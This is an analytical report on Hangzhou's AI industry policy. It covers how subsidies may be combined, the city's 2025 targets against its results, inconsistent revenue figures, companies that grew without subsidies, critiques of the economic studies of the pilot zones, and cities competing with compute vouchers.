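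A company that qualifies for two subsidies of the same kind in Hangzhou gets only the better one, under a rule that translates roughly as "take the better, take the higher, no repeats" (从优、就高、不重复). The company has to work out both payments on its own spending, because the higher percentage may come with a lower cap. Binjiang, for example, pays up to 50% of a contract with the city's AI computing centre, to a maximum of 1 million yuan, while the city voucher pays up to 30% with a much higher cap. At the maximum rates, Binjiang pays more on contracts below about 3.3 million yuan, and the city pays more on larger ones. On a 5 million yuan contract, the company would get 1.5 million from the city or 1 million from Binjiang.

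Binjiang's amounts already include any provincial and city money for the same project, so a firm cannot add the city's payment on top. Shangcheng's 2025 draft is less clear about whether payments can be combined. It has the same ceilings as the city for foundation models, specialised models and filing, but uses the word "additional" only for the match on compute vouchers. It is therefore safer to assume that a developer could receive 50 million yuan only once, rather than from each government.

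The rule is unclear about what counts as "the same kind". A company could reasonably claim both a filing payment and a foundation model subsidy, because the first covers testing and the second covers training. The 2024 measures do not settle such cases, so a company would want to check with the bureau before budgeting for both.

Companies may also have to wait for the money. A West Lake District notice about paying nine companies under the district's 2025 AI policy was circulating online on 27 November 2026. If the notice was new at the time, those companies were still unpaid nearly eleven months after the policy year ended.

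## How far the policies shaped Hangzhou's AI industry

Hangzhou has beaten most of the AI targets that outsiders can check. Some of the targets required slower growth than the city already had, which weakens the results as evidence that its policies worked.

### Targets and results

In December 2020 the city set a goal of a 250 billion yuan AI industry by 2025. Its larger AI companies had earned 115.8 billion yuan in 2019, 17% more than the year before. If the two figures measure the same thing, the industry could have reached the target by growing about 14% a year, more slowly than it grew in 2019.

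Hangzhou's AI industry seems to have grown much faster. *WAIC落幕，杭州AI产业完成“年中秀”* (汪, 2026) puts the city's core AI industry revenue at 460 billion yuan, a figure released in May 2026. The article does not name the year the figure covers, but it is almost certainly 2025. *2116亿元背后的“量”与“质”* (刘, 2026) gives the city's 2026 target as more than 550 billion yuan, with growth of at least 20%. Growth of 20% from 460 billion would bring revenue to 552 billion, which matches that target.

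| Target for 2025 | Closest published result |
|---|---|
| AI industry of 250 billion yuan (set in 2020) | 460 billion yuan of core revenue |
| Core revenue above 390 billion yuan | 460 billion yuan |
| 700 larger core AI firms | Unclear |
| 50 EFLOPS of computing | 56 EFLOPS by April 2026 |
| 100 billion yuan in AI funds | Unclear |
| Two world-class foundation models | Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek |

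The 390 billion yuan target that the city announced in June 2025 is lower than the figure reported for 2024. *Hangzhou's AI industry booms, driving Zhejiang's growth* (2025) gives Hangzhou more than 70% of a provincial total above 570 billion yuan, or about 400 billion. (The article calls this profit, but it must be revenue.) Either the city set a target below its companies' revenue from the year before, or it used a narrower count.

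The target for foundation models was also easy. The mayor's annual report of 22 May 2025 already named DeepSeek and Qwen as local successes (杭州市人民政府, 2025), and the city set its target of two world-class models 13 days later.

Computing capacity is a better test because increasing it required building data centres. In April 2026, the Hangzhou government reported a capacity of 56 EFLOPS and ranked the city second in China (*Hangzhou's AI computing power ranks 2nd in China*, 2026), so the city probably reached its target of 50 EFLOPS close to the deadline. The fund target of 100 billion yuan is harder to judge because Hangzhou's "3+N" public funds already totalled 253.9 billion yuan across all industries in 2024, and the city could have met the target partly by relabelling existing funds.

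The oldest goal, set in 2019, was for Hangzhou to lead Chinese cities in AI by 2023. Nobody defined what leading meant, but the city evidently doesn't think it has succeeded. In December 2025 it made becoming China's leading city for AI one of its main objectives for 2026 to 2030, according to *Three ways Hangzhou is reshaping its AI economy*. Shanghai's government estimated that city's AI industry at more than 550 billion yuan in 2025, up over 30%, in *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026).

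Hangzhou has a better claim to lead in particular products. The market research firm IDC ranked three Hangzhou companies among the world's five largest suppliers of four-legged robots in the first half of 2026, as reported in 敖 and 李 (2026), *GDP18128亿元，同比增长5.2%！前三季度杭州经济数据发布，杭州经济“新”在何处？*. Exports by the city's AI firms rose 156% in the first seven months of the year, according to the same article.

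Core AI revenue reached 429.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, 28.6% more than a year earlier. That growth rate implies revenue of about 334 billion in the same months of 2025, which leaves about 126 billion for the last quarter of that year. Hangzhou needs about 120 billion in the last quarter of 2026 to pass its target, so it should succeed even if revenue that quarter is no higher than a year earlier.

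### Why the figures are hard to compare

The 2020 target was for the "scale" of the AI industry, a term the city did not define. Later targets are for the revenue of core AI firms above a size threshold. When a firm crosses that threshold, all its revenue enters the total, including what it was already earning. All of a security camera maker's sales may also count as AI revenue. Some of the apparent growth since 2019 could come from such changes in what is counted, and the city has not published a series using one definition that would allow them to be separated out.

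National figures suggest that local governments define the AI industry broadly. The Hangzhou government's *China's core AI industry poised to surpass 1 tln yuan this year* (2025) reports that a state research institute expected the country's core AI industry to exceed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. Zhejiang reported 713.1 billion yuan for that year, according to the Hangzhou government's *Zhejiang sets 1.2t yuan AI industry target for 2030* (2026). With Shanghai's 550 billion, the total is about 1.26 trillion, even without Beijing, Shenzhen or anywhere else. Zhejiang and Shanghai cannot have earned more than the whole country, so they must be counting sales that the institute leaves out.

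Even figures from the same year can conflict. 刘 gives 211.6 billion yuan for the first half of 2026. If both this figure and the nine-month total were correct, Hangzhou's AI firms would have earned more from July to September than in the previous six months. The most likely explanation is that the 211.6 billion covers January to May, since its growth rate of 23.4% is almost the same as the province's 23.6% for those five months.

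Later years will be even harder to compare because the city has since adopted another measure. According to *杭州锻造AI时代的“钢筋铁骨”* (张 and 郑, 2026), Hangzhou now wants AI and machine vision to become two "trillion-yuan clusters". A cluster can include sensors, robot bodies and industrial control systems as well as AI itself, so if Hangzhou announces a trillion yuan, that figure will not be comparable with the 460 billion.

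### The trials the ministry asked for

Hangzhou has reported some work on the policy trials. *Hangzhou seeks to become China's leading AI innovation hub*, a promotional piece, credits the city with leading reforms in data governance, public data sharing and smart-city development as a pilot zone. According to the mayor's 2025 report, the city had taken on five national trials in data infrastructure, and City Brain had set up a training ground for government AI models.

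The clearest legal experiment came much later, on 1 May 2026, when China's first local law on embodied-AI robots took effect in Hangzhou, covering their development, uses and safety. The city has also tried to find customers for AI firms. In December 2025 its state-owned finance group, 杭州金投, advertised 292 needs from government bodies and companies, and 362 technologies that might meet them. The number of resulting contracts would be a better measure of success than the length of either list.

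It is unclear how much the pilot zone designation contributed to these developments. The national data trials had their own approvals, and a city can pass a robot law without being a pilot zone.

The social experiments seem to have produced no public results. This is a loss because a survey of Hangzhou's workers that began in 2019 would now cover the years before and after large language models arrived, and no one can go back and collect the early answers.

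### Three companies that came before the subsidies, or did without them

Jack Ma and his partners founded Alibaba in Hangzhou in 1999, twenty years before the pilot zone. Its early money came from private investors, including Goldman Sachs and the Japanese firm SoftBank. The company started its cloud business in 2009. *Hangzhou's advantages in elevating AI industry* cites a list that ranked Alibaba first among China's AI companies, and its affiliate Ant Financial eighth, by the time the ministry chose Hangzhou.

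Wang Xingxing founded the robot maker Unitree in 2016, a year before the city's AI Town opened and three years before the designation. Venture capital firms and, later, large technology companies supplied most of its funding.

DeepSeek is the only one of the three that began after 2019. Liang Wenfeng, a Zhejiang University graduate, founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, his Hangzhou hedge fund. High-Flyer had already bought thousands of Nvidia processors for its own research, so DeepSeek started with computing power that most start-ups have to rent. It took no outside investment until 2026, when it raised about $7 billion at a valuation of $50 billion, as 汪 reports. That is roughly 190 times the annual value of Hangzhou's compute vouchers at their 2025 level.

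There is little documented public support for Alibaba, Unitree and DeepSeek. The voucher recipients named in district articles are much smaller companies. Alibaba benefits mainly as a supplier to subsidised firms, though West Lake's vouchers also helped ModelScope, which Alibaba runs. Unitree and DeepSeek may well have received research grants, tax relief or cheap premises, as many Chinese technology companies do. But there is no good evidence that a pilot-zone subsidy helped start DeepSeek, and Unitree was founded before the zone existed.

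### Who deserves the credit

Most of those who credit policy are officials or reporters for official newspapers. 刘, writing in the city's own daily, argues that early planning, suitable rules and a lively business community were all necessary, and that good timing alone does not explain Hangzhou's success. *拿下全省人工智能产业核心区 余杭9年闯出从“新星”到“核心区”进阶之路* (白 and 段, 2026) makes a similar case for Yuhang district. Yuhang opened the AI Town in 2017, when few people were talking about AI, and now has more than 200 core AI firms and 35 registered generative models, nearly a third of the province's total. One of the article's two writers works for the district's media centre.

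The argument is reasonable as far as it goes, but it supports a policy that came before the pilot zone. If cheap offices helped Yuhang in 2017, that benefit can't be attributed to the ministry's 2019 letter.

郑 (2026), in *开放场景“练兵”，AI产业加速成势 前8个月，浙江规上人工智能核心产业营收5828.7亿元*, emphasizes early customers instead. Young AI firms need places to try their products, and Zhejiang has many factories. At the car-parts maker Wanxiang, an AI camera system finds tiny defects in wheel bearings in half a second. At the solar company Chint, an AI maintenance agent has halved average repair times. 郑 credits localities for opening up such places and counts 210 exemplary uses of AI across the province.

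This is probably the best explanation of why AI firms do well in Zhejiang in particular, but it is less clearly evidence that policy helped them. Wanxiang and Chint are private manufacturers with their own reasons to want fewer defects and shorter repairs, and they might have bought the same systems without government help. It would be useful to know how many of the 210 customers would have gone ahead anyway.

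The mayor's report also says that the city's public funds back private business, with 93.8% of industry fund investment going to private projects in 2024. This figure shows that public money doesn't only reach state companies, but it doesn't identify the AI firms that the funds backed early, when other investors would not. The report adds that Hangzhou leaves companies alone, under the slogan "no disturbance without cause, a response to every request" (无事不扰，有求必应). *From robot dogs to AI doctors* (2026), by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, similarly credits the city with offering room to think creatively as well as infrastructure. If light interference is what mattered, that reflects well on the city's officials but suggests that much of their subsidy programme was unnecessary.

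Official media also provide some of the best evidence for the opposing view, that private success came first. A new AI park in Yuhang, 模域空间, opened in September 2025 and attracted more than 100 AI companies in under a year. Reporters for the provincial broadcaster attribute this to Alibaba's pull in the industry (邵 and 许, *从模型领跑到底盘筑牢 人工智能核心产业营收增长23.6%*, 2026). Firms there can work with Alibaba Cloud on site. But the district government built the park together with Alibaba, so the example partly supports both views.

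The order of events in 2025 supports the sceptics more clearly. Early that year, DeepSeek, Unitree and four other local start-ups became famous as the "Six Little Dragons". The city held a major meeting on becoming an AI hub in June and adopted the goal of national leadership in December. *Three ways Hangzhou is reshaping its AI economy* describes the city's ambitions as growing more explicit after the start-ups drew attention. Officials were, at least in part, responding to companies that had already succeeded.

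The success of Hangzhou's private AI companies is hard to separate from government policy, because Zhejiang University, which trained DeepSeek's founder and many of Alibaba's engineers, is a public university. Decades of state spending on education probably did more for the city's AI industry than anything in the 2019 pilot zone plan.

The subsidies are also small relative to the industry's revenue, which limits how much they can explain. The annual voucher budget equals about 0.05% of the city's core AI revenue. AI companies in West Lake earned 91.8 billion yuan in the first seven months of 2026, as 项 and colleagues report, while smaller firms there had received 16.6 million yuan in computing subsidies since 2024. Yuhang's Future Sci-Tech City, the business district that contains the AI Town, spends more. It paid out over 1.8 billion yuan in industrial support in 2025, according to 王's *中国（杭州）人工智能小镇澎湃“AI第一城”核心动能*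 (2026). That is about 1.6% of the area's core AI revenue of 115.5 billion yuan, and the support was not only for AI.

These ratios may somewhat understate how much the subsidies helped. Large companies earn most of the revenue, while the vouchers are meant for small ones, and a few hundred thousand yuan can keep a ten-person company going for months. The policies could therefore have helped many small firms survive without adding much to the city's total revenue. Testing this would require comparing subsidized firms with similar firms that got nothing.

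### What the studies can tell us

Economists have used the pilot zones in many studies, mostly with a method called difference-in-differences. If AI revenue rose by 80 in the pilot cities and by 50 in other cities over the same years, the estimated effect of the policy would be 30. This estimate is right only if revenue in the pilot cities would also have risen by 50 without the policy.

That is hard to believe for Hangzhou, because the ministry chose cities that were already ahead. They would probably have pulled further ahead once AI took off even without the title, and the method would count those gains as an effect of the policy.

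*Can artificial intelligence applications improve food supply capacity?* compares approved and unapproved cities in a sample of 296. It treats the science ministry's choice of cities as an "exogenous policy shock", meaning that the choice was unrelated to how the cities were already doing. The ministry's entry conditions contradict this. The study also measures food supply, which is weak evidence about AI companies.

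*Leveraging artificial intelligence policy for inclusive and sustainable youth entrepreneurship* addresses the concern that pilot cities lie in rich provinces and other cities in poor ones by repeating its analysis using only provinces that contain a pilot city. In this sample of 2,480 observations, the estimated effect on youth entrepreneurship stays positive. The paper concludes that the AI policy caused the rise.

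That conclusion is too strong. Comparing cities within Zhejiang still means comparing Hangzhou with places like Quzhou and Lishui, which have neither Alibaba nor Zhejiang University. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of control variables, more than tripling from 0.142 without them to 0.465 with them.

Other studies look at individual companies. *Artificial intelligence, green innovation efficiency, and public health benefits* finds that listed firms in pilot zones scored 0.018 higher on green research efficiency and 0.014 higher on the efficiency of that research's output, after allowing for a separate low-carbon city programme. *Enterprise AI applications and stock price crash risk* finds a lower risk of share-price crashes among firms in the science ministry's zones. It dates all 18 zones to 2019 and 2020, although Xinhua counted 15 in March 2021. The error matters because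 the method depends on knowing when each city joined.

Some researchers also study the industry ministry's application pilot zones. *Applications of artificial intelligence and urban innovation performance* uses these zones and correctly counts Hangzhou from 2021. *Artificial intelligence technology application and corporate ESG performance*, on companies' environmental and social records, appears to confuse the two ministries' programmes, naming the industry ministry's zones but describing the science ministry's aims, including social experiments. Since Hangzhou holds both titles, a study of either programme may pick up effects of the other.

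These studies all estimate an average effect across many cities, so they can't isolate the effect on Hangzhou, and none measures the growth of the AI industry itself. There seems to be no sound study of what the designation did for Hangzhou. It would be difficult to compare Hangzhou with cities that resembled it before 2019 but never became pilot zones, because Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Suzhou all became pilot zones too. The vouchers would be easier to study, because the city could compare firms that applied just before the year's money ran out with firms that applied just after.

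### Cities bidding against each other

Hangzhou's subsidies are not unusual, which weakens the case that they explain some of its success. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of compute vouchers covering up to 30% of rental costs, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). The city also announced 300 million yuan of vouchers for using other companies' models, covering up to 50% of the contract, and 100 million for buying training data. If the 600 million yuan is for one year, Shanghai's compute vouchers are about twice as generous as Hangzhou's relative to the size of each city's AI industry.

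Beijing's main offer comes from a single development zone, which gives out 100 million yuan in computing vouchers a year. Like Hangzhou, the zone pays up to 30% of a contract's value, but *经开区2025年下半年“算力券”办事指南* allows each firm up to 20 million yuan a year. A firm with a 50 million yuan contract could get 15 million there, compared with 8 million under Hangzhou's 2024 rules. Smaller cities also offer subsidies. Xiamen, in Fujian, offers up to 10 million yuan for an AI research project and up to 30 million for a new innovation platform, under 厦门市人民政府办公厅's *厦门市进一步推动人工智能产业高质量发展若干措施* (2026).

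This competition began before the vouchers. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025), which draws on local policies from 2017 and 2018, describes competition between cities for talent as one of the main features of Chinese AI policy and reports that second-tier cities launched many of the new schemes.

Shangcheng district recently persuaded Beijing-based Zhipu to open a second national headquarters there. The district hopes for more than 10 billion yuan each in computing investment and revenue, according to *94.1%增长背后的“换芯”逻辑 从CBD到CID 城要完成超常规一跃* (李, 王 and colleagues, 2026). Some of this may be new business, but any sales that Zhipu records in Hangzhou instead of Beijing will raise Hangzhou's AI revenue without raising China's.

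A city that stops bidding may lose firms to its neighbours, so each city has a reason to keep raising its offer, even if they would all save money by stopping. Firms get cheaper computing, and some will use it for research they could not otherwise afford. Hangzhou has now raised its offer with a plan to give out 1 billion yuan of AI service vouchers from 2026 to 2028, an average of 333 million a year, and a one-person company can claim up to 10 million yuan a year for computing, according to *争创人工智能创新发展第一城 杭州，让 AI 创意落地生长* (陆, 2026). At a 30% subsidy rate, the company would have to spend more than 33 million yuan on computing to collect the full amount.
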